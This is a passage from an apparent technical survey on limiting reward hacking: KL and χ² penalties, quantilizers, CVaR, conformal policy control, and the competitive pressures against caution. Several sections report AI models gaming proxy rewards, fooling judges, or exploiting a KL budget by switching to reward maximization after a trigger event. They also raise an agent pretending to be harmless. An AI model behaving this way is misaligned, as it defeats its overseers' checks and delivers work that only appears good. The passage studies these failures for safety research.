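| Chatbot | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The chatbot has the same figure in both KL columns because it gives only one answer, so penalizing its actions already covers everything it does. Without a penalty, its true reward fell to 9.16. The χ² penalty prevented this drop and improved on the base policy slightly more than KL did, although the difference between the two penalties is within the variation between runs. Performance also depended less on the strength of the χ² penalty than on that of the KL penalty.

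In glucose monitoring, the choice between KL and χ² mattered much less than what the penalty covered. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions alone stays small even when this happens. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the same problem in language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

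None of the six penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues tried did well in the pandemic simulator. The best, a KL penalty on states alone, scored −10.24, while a policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65. The penalty therefore achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement over the base policy. The base policy was far from a good one, so penalizing departures from it was bound to limit improvement.

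### When the base policy only predicts people

A χ² or KL penalty protects against anything the base policy would almost never do. But a language model's base policy is a prediction of what people would write, and it can assign bad behavior a higher probability than it has among people.

KL divergence is not symmetric, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but a model trained to imitate them takes it 0.5% of the time. Training keeps KL(person ‖ imitator) small, and here it is only about 0.005. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

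A careful imitator assigns some probability to people starting to maximize reward after some new event, and Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent can exploit this. If the event and the switch take Δ bits to describe, the agent can wait for the event and then maximize reward for any length of time, while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays at about 0.69·Δ.

A total limit of 20 nats would allow a switch of about 29 bits, less than four characters of text. A limit that tight might hold for an agent's whole lifetime. But developers usually apply the penalty to each token, the short piece of text a model writes in one step, so the total can grow with the length of the task. An average divergence of 0.1 nats per token over 1,000 tokens adds up to 100 nats, enough for a switch of 144 bits.

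Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the teacher that fell silent shows this one-time use of the divergence limit. When they made the conversation longer without raising the total limit, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a limit of 10 and rose with a limit of 20. This happened even though the average divergence per token fell, which would suggest behavior closer to the base model's.

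The experiment was small, with three training runs at the higher limit and four at the lower one, of which the researchers discarded one because the agent had not learned to earn much reward. It supports only part of the theory. The agent exploited silence, a simple habit that the imitator failed to rule out. It neither waited for a new event nor planned to take control of its reward, and Cohen and colleagues say that both the base model and the training were too weak to test that.

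They also show that some alternatives to limiting KL divergence are worse. One is to limit the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under such a limit, only the actions that maximize the proxy reward become more likely, even if the base policy copies a trusted person perfectly. A KL limit at least prevents the new policy from taking actions that the base policy would never take.

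Their stricter alternative uses the pessimistic imitator as the base policy. Suppose two plausible models of a person disagree slightly about a familiar situation. One gives probabilities of 70% and 30% to two actions, and the other gives 60% and 40%. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, 60% and 30%, and asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. In an unfamiliar situation, one model might give 90% and 10%, and the other 10% and 90%. The imitator then takes each action only 10% of the time and asks for help the other 80%.

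This restores the guarantee. As long as the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, an agent within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the person. The agent cannot avoid this limit by waiting for new events.

The drawback is that the agent will often have to stop and ask for help. The probability of asking goes to zero, since the sum of its cubes over all time is finite, but this can take a long time. For example, a probability of t^−0.34 at step t would satisfy the condition, and the agent would still ask about 14,000 times in its first million steps. If nobody is available to help, it has to do nothing whenever it would have asked.

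The agent may also end up less capable. Cohen and colleagues expect their approach to perform somewhat better than a human, but not optimally, because the best strategies may be ones no person would ever try. They suggest using several trained models to approximate the set of plausible models, but hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, since a few models might all omit the same possibility.

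### When does caution pay?

The cost of rejecting unusual answers depends on how many of them are good. In the Best-of-N example, suppose a right answer is worth 1, and that a share s of the rare top-scoring answers are not mistakes but brilliant answers worth 2. At N = 512, a rare answer turns up 40% of the time, and Best-of-N returns it. The average true reward is then about

0.6 + 0.4 · 2s.

A cautious rule that rejects every rare answer scores 1. This puts it 0.4 ahead if all the rare answers are mistakes, level if half of them are brilliant, and 0.4 behind if all of them are brilliant.

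The share s depends on how the reward model errs on rare answers. The OASST reward model's top choices on BigBench-Hard were nearly all wrong, so discarding them easily improved results. Caution made almost no difference with Huang and colleagues' Llama reward model, because few of its top choices were overrated.

For tasks beyond what people can do, a good answer is rare by definition. A proof that nobody has thought of is unlikely under any model of human writing, and so is a clever false proof. A cautious rule based only on how unusual an answer is would reject both. A proof checker can tell them apart, so a developer with one can let the model move much further from its base policy. But the checker evaluates only the proof. Li and colleagues' rewards were accurate about math, and the model trained on them without a KL penalty still became worse at answering factual questions.

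## How should the degree of caution be chosen?

Every cautious method has a setting that the designer must choose, such as a quantilizer's fraction q or the strength of a penalty. The best setting yields the most true reward, which the designer cannot observe outside a simulator.

In *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?*, Armstrong points out that the effect of q on a quantilizer's true reward is easy to predict only near 0 and 1. The reward should rise as q moves away from 0, where the quantilizer maximizes, or from 1, where it only imitates. In between, the reward might increase as q falls and then collapse just past its peak, stay almost flat over a wide range, or have several peaks.

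The designer may not know which of these curves applies. Suppose there are two possibilities: in one, the agent causes a disaster worth −100 if q is below 0.1, and in the other, it does useful work worth 10 only if q is below 0.05. No value of q both avoids the disaster and allows the useful work. A q below 0.05 has the higher expected value only if the first possibility has a probability below about 9%, so choosing q requires the kind of probabilities that the designer hoped to do without.

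Armstrong's other example is an AI that finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. Whether a cautious AI should press it depends on whether the button starts a launch or cancels one.

A commenter replied that any critical value of q should show up as a large gap in the scores used to rank the actions. But those scores are proxy rewards, and the true reward can drop sharply where the proxy rises smoothly. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems for agents that are part of the world they act in, warns that adjusting q will seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. Everitt and colleagues ask whether a quantilizer could adjust its own threshold as it gains experience, and leave the question open.

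### What the settings mean

Let X be the true reward of a plan, which the agent is uncertain about. The table compares the common rules on Case B of the three-route example, where the new route is worth 10 with probability 90% and −20 with probability 10%, and the known route is worth 6.

| Setting | What the agent does | More cautious when | Rejects the new route when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance weight v | Maximizes E[X] − v·Var(X) | v is larger | v > 0.012 |
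| Value at Risk, share α | Maximizes the value at the α-quantile of X | α is smaller | α ≤ 10% |
| Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR), share α | Maximizes the average of X over its worst α share | α is smaller | α < 75% |
| Number of samples n | Maximizes the lowest X among n sampled rewards | n is larger | A sample includes the bad outcome (65% of the time at n = 10) |
| Belief share β | Maximizes the lowest X among the likeliest models, which together hold more than β of its belief | β is larger | β ≥ 90% |
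| Fraction q | Picks at random from the top q of a base distribution | q is larger | 90% of the time at q = 0.1, with the base distribution used earlier |
| Penalty weight λ | Maximizes proxy reward − λ·penalty | λ is larger | λ times the new route's extra penalty exceeds 4 |

A variance penalty also lowers the score of an option that might turn out unusually well. Suppose the new route is worth 10 with probability 90% and 1,000 otherwise. Either value is higher than the known route's, but the variance is about 88,000, so an agent with v = 0.0123 scores the new route at about −976 and takes the known route.

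Value at Risk doesn't depend on how bad the worst outcomes are. At α = 15%, the agent takes the new route in Case B, and would do so even if the bad outcome were −20,000 instead of −20. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) prefer CVaR partly for this reason. Their other reason is that linear programming can find the policy with the best CVaR, whereas finding the policy with the best Value at Risk is computationally intractable in general.

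CVaR also accounts for probabilities, which a pure worst-case planner ignores. If the chance of the bad outcome fell to one in a million, an agent with α = 10% would take the new route. In Case C, the known route has a 1% chance of being worth −1, but the average over the worst tenth of that route's outcomes is still 5.3. The agent therefore takes the known route and gives up 1.07, whereas the worst-case planner idles and gives up 7.

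*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that maximizing CVaR is equivalent to a robust optimization problem. The average over the worst α share is therefore the lowest expected value that can result from changing the agent's probabilities, if no possibility may become more than 1/α times as likely. At α = 50%, the bad outcome in Case B can become at most twice as likely, which lowers the new route's value to 0.8·10 − 0.2·20 = 4. The agent switches routes at α = 75%, where the chance of the bad outcome can reach 10%/0.75 = 13.3%, the level at which the known route becomes the better choice.

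A designer can therefore set α by asking how far wrong the agent's probabilities might be. Someone who thinks the agent could underestimate dangers by a factor of two would choose 50%. This still requires a judgment about the agent's record of estimating risks, but that record is easier to check than a complete account of what people want. The method doesn't help with dangers to which the agent assigns zero probability.

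Papers use the symbol α in opposite ways. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, as in the table, α = 0.95 means averaging over the worst 95% of outcomes, which is only slightly cautious. In Brown and colleagues' work and in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), α = 0.95 means averaging over the worst 5%.

### More samples make an agent more cautious

The robot designed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues becomes more cautious as n, the number of rewards it samples, increases. If a plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the lowest sample keeps falling as n grows, but the average of the lowest tenth of the samples soon stabilizes.

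| Samples | Lowest sample, on average | Mean of the lowest tenth, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.54 | −1.54 |
| 100 | −2.51 | −1.73 |
| 1,000 | −3.24 | −1.75 |

A faster computer, which can draw more samples, would therefore make the robot more cautious even though its beliefs had not changed. Averaging over a fixed share of the samples avoids this, because extra samples then only make the estimate more precise.

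The length of the task also matters if the robot takes a separate minimum at each step. Suppose a route crosses 25 cells whose values are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The route's total value has a standard deviation of 5, and the lowest of 10 samples of that total averages −7.7. If the robot instead takes the lowest of 10 samples for each cell and adds them up, the average is −38.5, so the penalty is five times as large for the same n. On a route of 100 cells, it would be ten times as large.

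### What a little caution costs

Brown and colleagues let the user mix the average with the tail. Their agent maximizes

m·E[X] + (1 − m)·CVaR(X),

where m = 1 ignores risk and m = 0 considers only the tail. The uncertainty in X comes from a probability distribution over rewards, which can come from demonstrations or from inverse reward design.

One experiment used a factory machine that ages through four stages. At each stage, the agent can replace expensive parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average, but it carries a small chance of a very large loss, which grows as the machine ages. With m = 1, the agent never replaces anything. With m = 0 and a tail of the worst 1%, it sometimes replaces parts in the second and third stages and always does so in the fourth. With m between 0 and 1, it gives up a little expected reward for a large improvement in the tail.

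The designer can plot the best available combinations of average and tail to see how much expected value must be given up for each improvement in the tail. In Case B, switching to the known route lowers expected value by 1 and raises the average of the worst tenth of outcomes from −20 to 6, which looks worthwhile to anyone who doubts the probabilities. In Case C, switching from the known route to idling lowers expected value by 5.93 and raises the worst possible outcome from −1 to 0, which looks like a poor trade.

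Estimates of how much reward caution gives up are only as good as the agent's beliefs, and they also depend on the reference point. In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues showed the agent one demonstration on a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator had stayed on white, so the penalty for red was unclear. At the most cautious setting, the agent avoided red altogether when it measured its reward relative to the demonstrator's. When it measured absolute reward, it took a shortcut through a red cell, because the white cells might also carry high penalties and the longer route crossed more of them.

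The right degree of caution depends on what is at stake. Brown and colleagues compare a self-driving car that meets an unknown object on the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unknown pattern on the floor. The car should slow down or change lanes, while the robot can carry on. Even the car can be too cautious, for example if it never merges onto a busy highway.

### The best q

For a quantilizer, a designer who knows the average harm of the base distribution can calculate the best setting. Suppose that proxy scores under the base distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The top fraction q then has an average score of 100 − 50q. If ordinary actions do an average hidden harm of k, the quantilizer does at most k/q, as long as the proxy never underrates an action. The guaranteed true reward is

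100 − 50q − k/q.

A smaller q raises the average score but loosens the limit on harm. The slope of the formula is −50 + k/q², which is zero at

q = √(k/50).

For k = 0.1, the best q is about 0.045, and the guaranteed value is about 95.5.

The designer can measure the spread of proxy scores, but k is a guess about harm that the proxy misses. The table shows what happens if the designer assumes k = 0.1 and is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

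| Actual k | Guaranteed value at q = 0.045 | Best q | Guaranteed value at the best q | Loss from the wrong q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97.5 | 0.014 | 98.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 95.5 | 0.045 | 95.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 75.4 | 0.141 | 85.9 | 10.5 |

Because of the square root, a tenfold error in k changes the best q only about threefold. But underestimating the harm loses ten times as much as overestimating it. If the actual k is above about 2.2, the guarantee at q = 0.045 is worse than the value of imitating the base distribution.

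A designer who is unsure of k should therefore lean toward caution, and averaging over the possible values of k shows how far. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1. The guaranteed value falls in proportion to k, so the designer should use the mean, 0.505, rather than a middling guess such as 0.1. Using the mean gives q = 0.10 and an average guarantee of about 90, while using 0.1 gives q = 0.045 and an average guarantee of 86.5.

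Measuring k can take a lot of work. If each harmful action does 1,000 units of harm, k = 0.1 means that one action in 10,000 is harmful. To be 95% confident that harmful actions are no more common than that, the designer would have to check about 30,000 ordinary actions and find no harmful ones. The designer would also have to recognize a harmful action when checking it, and to know that no action could do more than 1,000 units of harm.

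### Starting cautious and relaxing

A designer without an estimate of k can start with a setting so cautious that the agent does nothing, then relax it until the agent becomes useful. Turner and colleagues suggest this for λ, the penalty weight in their work on side effects, which loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks the reward might be. They write that a designer can "seemingly" lower λ until the agent behaves effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. Their suggestion is based on tiny grid worlds, where they could see whether the agent had pushed a crate into a corner.

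Turner made a similar proposal in an earlier essay, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. The designer gives the agent a small impact budget, raises it slowly, and stops as soon as the agent is intelligent enough to be useful. With a large budget, an agent with bad goals might pretend to be harmless, but under this scheme it has only a small budget to misuse. Turner concedes a critic's point that the scheme tempts people to be greedy, since after ten increases without an accident, an eleventh looks safe and offers more performance. Turner still prefers it to a design with no adjustable budget, in which nobody would know beforehand how much impact the agent would tolerate.

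Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, considered lowering the weight on an impact penalty in steps and concluded that this did not seem especially safe. The AI might do nothing for a million steps, and the next step might skip the safe range and make the AI dangerous.

For example, suppose a careful plan earns 6 with an impact of 1, and a drastic plan earns 10 with an impact of 2. The agent does nothing if λ is above 6, chooses the careful plan if λ is between 4 and 6, and chooses the drastic plan if λ is below 4. A designer who starts λ at 100 and keeps halving it will try 6.25 and then 3.125, so the agent will go straight from doing nothing to the drastic plan.

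Smaller steps would solve that problem, but sometimes no safe range exists. If the careful plan earns 4 instead of 6, no value of λ makes the agent choose it, because the agent does nothing when λ is above 5 and takes the drastic plan when λ is below 5. With a fixed limit of 1 on impact, the agent would choose the careful plan in both versions, so a hard limit can be safer to relax than a penalty weight.

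Armstrong and Levinstein think even a limit would fail for some tasks. They measure impact by comparing the world with one in which nobody ever switched the AI on. If people notice that the AI has done anything, the news could affect economic policy and the future of AI development, so the AI may have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact. They therefore look for ways to keep the penalty high but exempt the one effect the designer wants.

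In their example, an AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and the penalty compares only worlds in which the recommended stock turned out to be best. A random pick would have succeeded one time in 1,000, so good advice doesn't count as impact, but taking over the stock exchange would still count. The designer has to describe the desired effect, which is often easier than listing every harmful one.

The order is different during training in a simulator, where mistakes hurt nobody. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* starts with α at 1, which ignores risk, and gradually lowers it to the intended level. An agent that trained on only the worst 5% of its attempts from the beginning would discard the other 95% and never learn from the successful ones. Turner and colleagues raised their SafeLife penalty slowly for a similar reason.

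### Choosing a tolerance for harm

A designer could instead say how much harm is acceptable and use data to set λ or q. Conformal methods are designed to do this, using past cases with known outcomes to work out how far to trust a prediction.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to single decisions, such as choosing a medical treatment. A prediction set is a list of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. For a patient with a cough, it might contain bronchitis and pneumonia. Kiyani and colleagues prove that an agent that wants the highest value it can guarantee 95% of the time should choose the action whose worst outcome across the answers in a well-designed set is best. Their algorithm builds these sets from any predictive model. The guarantee holds even if the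 model is poor, but the sets are then larger and the choices more cautious.

This is worst-case planning with a limit on which possibilities count. In Case B, a set with 95% coverage must include the bad outcome, so the agent takes the known route. If the bad outcome had a one-in-a-million chance, the set could leave it out and the agent would take the new route. Like Value at Risk, however, the guarantee does not limit how bad the remaining 5% of cases can be. The method also assumes that the value of each action under each answer is known, as when a doctor is unsure whether a patient has pneumonia but knows the harm of leaving it untreated. When the reward itself is in doubt, the designer would need past cases with known true rewards.

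Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, come closer to choosing q from data. They start with a safe policy D, such as an earlier version of a model, and a new policy π that someone has optimized but not tested. The controlled policy takes action a with a probability proportional to

min(π(a), b·D(a)).

The cap b works much like 1/q in a quantilizer. Raising b shifts the agent's behavior from the safe policy toward the new one. The user states a tolerance, such as harm in at most 5% of cases, and the method uses it to find b.

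1. Collect actions taken by the safe policy and record which of them did harm.
2. Starting from the smallest b, estimate how often the controlled policy would do harm, by giving more weight to the recorded actions that it would take more often.
3. Add an allowance for the next action, on the assumption that it will be harmful.
4. Raise b and repeat, and stop just before the estimate first exceeds the tolerance.

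The direction of the search matters because a designer who tested every b and chose the boldest one that looked safe would often pick one whose risk had been underestimated by chance. Prinster and colleagues prove that with their search, harm exceeds the tolerance on average by at most a small amount, which depends on how much b would change if one recorded case were replaced.

The amount of data limits how far the agent can depart from the safe policy. If none of n recorded actions did harm and the tolerance is 5%, the allowance in step 3 alone prevents the controlled policy from making any action more than about n/19 times as likely as the safe policy does, which is about 5 times for 100 records and 53 times for 1,000. If the tolerance is one in a million, the agent needs about a million harmless records before it can depart from the safe policy at all, so the method suits common, mild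 failures better than rare catastrophes.

Prinster and colleagues tested it on a small language model that proposed sequences in an artificial protein design task. Without control, more than 80% of the model's proposals were soon infeasible, meaning that nobody could make them. With tolerances above 60%, the model found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled version, probably because it wasted fewer tests. A 60% tolerance is loose, but each failure here wastes only one test. In another experiment, where a program chose its own training examples and the tolerance was 20%, the controlled program sometimes made more accurate predictions than the uncontrolled one.

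The guarantee is an average over many cases, so it doesn't show that any particular action is safe, and it can fail if the agent's situation changes. The exact weights also take too much computation, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem does not cover. Still, the designer needs only a safe policy to start from and a way to recognize one kind of harm after it has happened, which is much less than specifying the complete true reward.

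### Can more caution lead to more reward hacking?

Leaning toward caution makes sense only if more caution means less reward hacking. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that more caution led to more of it. They trained a language model, Qwen3-14B, in two stages. The offline stage used pairs of better and worse answers and penalized moving away from the original model. In the online stage, the model produced new answers and learned from the average score of three small reward models. The true reward was accuracy on grade-school math problems.

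To measure hacking, they divided the proxy reward and the true reward each by its starting size, subtracted the true reward from the proxy, and added up the positive gaps over the online stage.

| Strength of the offline penalty | Cumulative hacking damage | Disagreement among reward models | Variety of the model's word choices (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 | about 0.81–0.82 |
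| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 | about 0.81–0.82 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 | about 0.81–0.82 |

The proposed explanation is that a strong offline penalty narrows the range of answers the model gives. These answers fall where the reward models are unreliable, and online training exploits the errors.

The evidence for this is weak. Three values in random order have a one-in-six chance of matching the penalty's order perfectly, so the ordering alone is not statistically significant, although the paper reports p < 0.05. The entropies barely differ, so there is little sign that the penalty narrowed anything. The paper's proof even supports the opposite conclusion, since it ends by showing that entropy cannot fall as the penalty grows. The most cautious model's answers were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the other models' answers, not further away. Disagreement among the reward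 models did rise with the penalty, but mostly between the first two levels, whereas most of the damage appeared at the third.

The measure of damage has problems too. The gap was negative most of the time, meaning the proxy did worse than the true reward relative to where each had started, which is the reverse of reward hacking. For the least cautious model, the gap fell as low as −3 million, presumably because one of the starting values was close to zero. Dividing by such different starting values makes it hard to compare damage between models.

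The online stage had its own penalty for moving away from the offline model, and that penalty increased with the offline setting. Because the three runs differed in both stages, the experiment can't show which stage caused the damage.

Sahoo and colleagues fit a curve to the three points and recommend keeping the penalty below about 1.08. They acknowledge that a curve with three free parameters will pass through any three such points exactly, so the number is not a usable guide. They call for tests with at least five to eight penalty strengths and at least three runs of each. Such tests would also need to hold the online penalty fixed. Until someone runs them, the result is a reason to check that caution in one stage of training still helps in the next, but it doesn't justify using less caution.

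## Would cautious agents lose out to less cautious ones?

A designer who has found a good degree of caution may still lose customers to designers who use less of it. The argument that this will happen has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Caution lowers an agent's measured performance, such as its benchmark scores or its speed.
2. Developers and buyers choose agents by their measured performance.
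3. Cautious agents therefore disappear, even if they would have earned more true reward.

Measured performance is a proxy for what buyers want. If the argument is right, buyers who choose agents by measured performance make the same kind of mistake as an agent that chooses actions by maximizing a proxy reward.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies describe a similar pressure, writing that intense competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Their concern is the speed of AI development, but competition would presumably also discourage companies from using a planning rule that made a product score worse.

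### How much performance would a cautious design give up?

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider agents that optimize less strongly when in use, such as the quantilizer and the satisficer, which takes the first action whose value passes a threshold. They expect such designs to reduce performance significantly, because the restrictions apply uniformly to the agent's planning and execution, and they do not expect them to be an efficient way to make AI safer.

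The judgment applies best to agents that are uniformly cautious. A quantilizer, for example, gives up proxy reward on a routine task where the proxy is accurate, just as it does on a task where the proxy is badly wrong. The judgment applies less well to methods that hold back mainly where the proxy is unreliable, such as the penalty on unfamiliar answers that made Best-of-N more accurate. It is only a paragraph long and includes no measurements, but the earlier arithmetic supports it in at least one case, where quantilizing a whole plan of 100 decisions kept only a tenth of the improvement.

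Shah and colleagues are more hopeful about other limits. An agent can train against a robust criterion such as minimax regret, which amounts to assuming an adversary will pick the world where the agent has the most room to improve. The purest forms of this approach would also make the agent less capable, but the researchers think it may be possible to lose much less capability and keep the safety benefits.

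Their other candidate is myopic training, which ignores everything after a short horizon. Suppose a coding agent first writes tests and then writes code to pass them. If its training rewards the final result, the agent has an incentive to write tests that are easy to pass. Myopic training scores the test-writing step regardless of whether the later code passes, which removes that incentive. However, a naive version could produce an agent that can't plan ahead at all.

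The proposed remedy is approval feedback, in which a trusted overseer scores each step by how sensible it looks. A useful test then earns reward even though its benefits come later. The overseer doesn't need to spot the exploit, because an easy test doesn't look very useful. Of the designs that limit optimization, Shah and colleagues identify this one as having been tried in frontier systems, and say that only more experiments can show whether the others can be made competitive.

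*MONA* (2025), which introduced this combination, treats the horizon as a way to trade off safety and performance, but a longer horizon does not always improve performance. Suppose one plan earns 1, 0 and 5 over three steps, and another earns 0, 2 and 0. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the first plan and earns 6 in total. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares 1 with 2, picks the second plan, and earns only 2. An agent that looks three steps ahead picks the first again. Extra caution can therefore leave performance unchanged, or even improve it, at some settings. For the same reason, *MONA* offers no proof that short horizons rule out reward hacking. A myopic agent might still find a hack by chance, though this is much less likely than finding one by searching.

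As agents improve, some precautions may also become a greater disadvantage in the market. Shah and colleagues note that today's agents are unreliable enough that users want to check their plans anyway. Once agents rarely make mistakes, users may prefer one that works unattended, and an agent that keeps asking for approval will look slow, besides taking up its supervisor's time.

### Why some developers drop the KL penalty

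The clearest sign that developers will give up a precaution for performance is that some have dropped the KL penalty, which keeps a language model close to its starting point during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of models with downloadable weights, leave the penalty out when a fixed rule checks the answers, because it slows training and may not improve performance.

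Both reasons hold up for the task the reward measures. But in Li and colleagues' experiments, the penalty also prevented most of the damage to factual accuracy and calibration, which the reward didn't measure. A team that looked only at math scores would see a benefit and no harm in leaving out the penalty. According to the argument, this is how caution disappears.

But these developers dropped the penalty where the proxy is hardest to fool, and a careful designer might well do the same. It would be more worrying if they also dropped it when a trained reward model or another language model does the grading. Ackermann and colleagues warn that doing so risks reward hacking.

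They also propose a replacement. An answer that fools a grader often sits on a sharp peak of the proxy reward, where a small change, for example in formatting, makes the score jump. Real quality seldom changes so abruptly. They therefore train the model to maximize

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average proxy reward and ∇J, its gradient, measures how steeply J changes as the model's parameters change. The second term steers training toward flatter regions, where their theory says the proxy is more likely to be accurate. Nothing in it ties the model to its starting point.

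In one test, a model with half a billion parameters was trained on grade-school math, with a somewhat larger model as the judge of its answers. The judge was given the correct answers. Without the extra term, the gradient grew sharply just as the smaller model began to fool the judge, and its true reward collapsed. With the term, the true reward kept improving. Ackermann and colleagues report better results than with a KL penalty whether the grader was a reward model, a set of fixed rules or a language model. The theory assumes continuous actions, which language models don't have, and the method could still settle in a region that is flat but wrong. If the results carry over to large models, though, developers would have a commercial reason to adopt this form of caution.

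### When buyers reward caution

Reward hacking makes products worse, so buyers have reason to avoid it when they can see it. A company will eventually notice if its coding agent writes software that passes the tests but doesn't work. It is much less likely to notice a slight loss of factual accuracy, or a security hole that nobody has exploited yet. Competition should therefore favor caution against failures that show up quickly in the customer's own work.

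Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes in a wider effect, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that responsible practices attract good employees, that rival companies copy those practices to compete for staff, and that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. He gives no figures, and his company benefits if people believe this. He also concedes that the effect is stronger for a company in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

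Investors do not always punish a company for delaying. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Reuters (cited in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). One morning's trading is weak evidence, since the essay announcing the delay also proposed laws that would bind Anthropic's rivals as well.

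A developer might also give up a capability that few customers pay for. Suppose a company removes material about cyberattacks from a model's training data to limit misuse. The model gets worse at hacking but can keep its place in general rankings if its other skills don't suffer. However, Shah and colleagues warn that suppressing a dangerous capability may impair beneficial uses too much to be practical.

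Filtering data changes what a model knows, not how it chooses among actions, so even successful filtering would not show how much capability a model loses by planning cautiously. A developer can probably accept the loss of some knowledge much more easily than lower performance on every task.

### Who bears the losses?

Even if buyers can't detect recklessness, it may still fail in the long run if the people who profit from it also pay for its failures. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 and bets a fixed share f of their wealth again and again, at even money, with a 60% chance of winning each time. A win multiplies their wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. Over many bets, the typical growth factor per bet is

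(1 + f)^0.6 · (1 − f)^0.4.

| Share staked | Typical growth per bet | Median wealth after 100 bets | Average wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 7.5 | 50 |
| 40% | −0.2% | 0.78 | 2,200 |
| 100% | Ruin | 0 | 83 million |

Staking 20% makes wealth grow fastest, a result known as the Kelly criterion. Staking 40% slowly loses money even though every bet is favorable. Staking everything gives by far the highest average wealth, but only because of a tiny chance of winning all 100 bets. The chance of winning even the first ten is 0.6%. An agent that maximized its expected wealth would stake everything, and would almost certainly lose all its money before its cautious competitors had doubled theirs.

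A gambler can also be too cautious. One who plans for the worst case bets nothing, because any bet might lose, and falls behind those who bet 10% or 20% of their money.

Overconfidence causes the same trouble as recklessness. For even-money bets with a winning chance of p, the best share to stake is 2p − 1. A gambler who thinks p is 70% when it is 60% will stake 40% and slowly lose money. If the same gambler halves the stake to allow for error, it happens to be the best amount, 20%. If p really is 70%, halving the stake reduces growth from 8.6% to 6.3% per bet. Giving up that much growth seems reasonable for protection against a proxy that overrates an agent's plans.

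If somebody else covers part of each loss, so that the gambler pays only a share h, the stake that makes the gambler's own wealth grow fastest rises to 0.6/h − 0.4, up to a maximum of 100%.

| Share of each loss the gambler pays | Best stake for the gambler |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 75% | 40% |
| 50% | 80% |
| About 43% or less | Everything |

If outsiders pay for all the losses, the gambler profits even from a bet that wins only 40% of the time and loses money on average for everyone combined. Competition then favors recklessness. This applies to an agent that earns trading profits for its owner while making a market crash more likely, because other people would bear most of the damage from a crash.

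Competitive results are also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters, regardless of who bears the harm. Suppose reckless companies grow 10% a year with a 1% annual chance of ruin, and cautious companies grow 8% a year with no such risk. After ten years, about 90% of the reckless companies are still in business, and each is 20% larger than a cautious one that started at the same size. Anyone judging by these results would conclude that caution was the worse strategy.

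### A race that nobody wants to lose

A developer may cut precautions even when it would suffer from a disaster as much as anyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

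Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill affects the outcome much more than cutting corners does.

The teams settle on a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all teams choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

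- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = s·e, so the team gains ε·s·e/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This loses ε/n.

The two balance when

s = μ/(e·n),

or at full safety if this number is above 1. More enmity and more teams both lower s.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of a disaster at μ = 2, calculated from their formulas.

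| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

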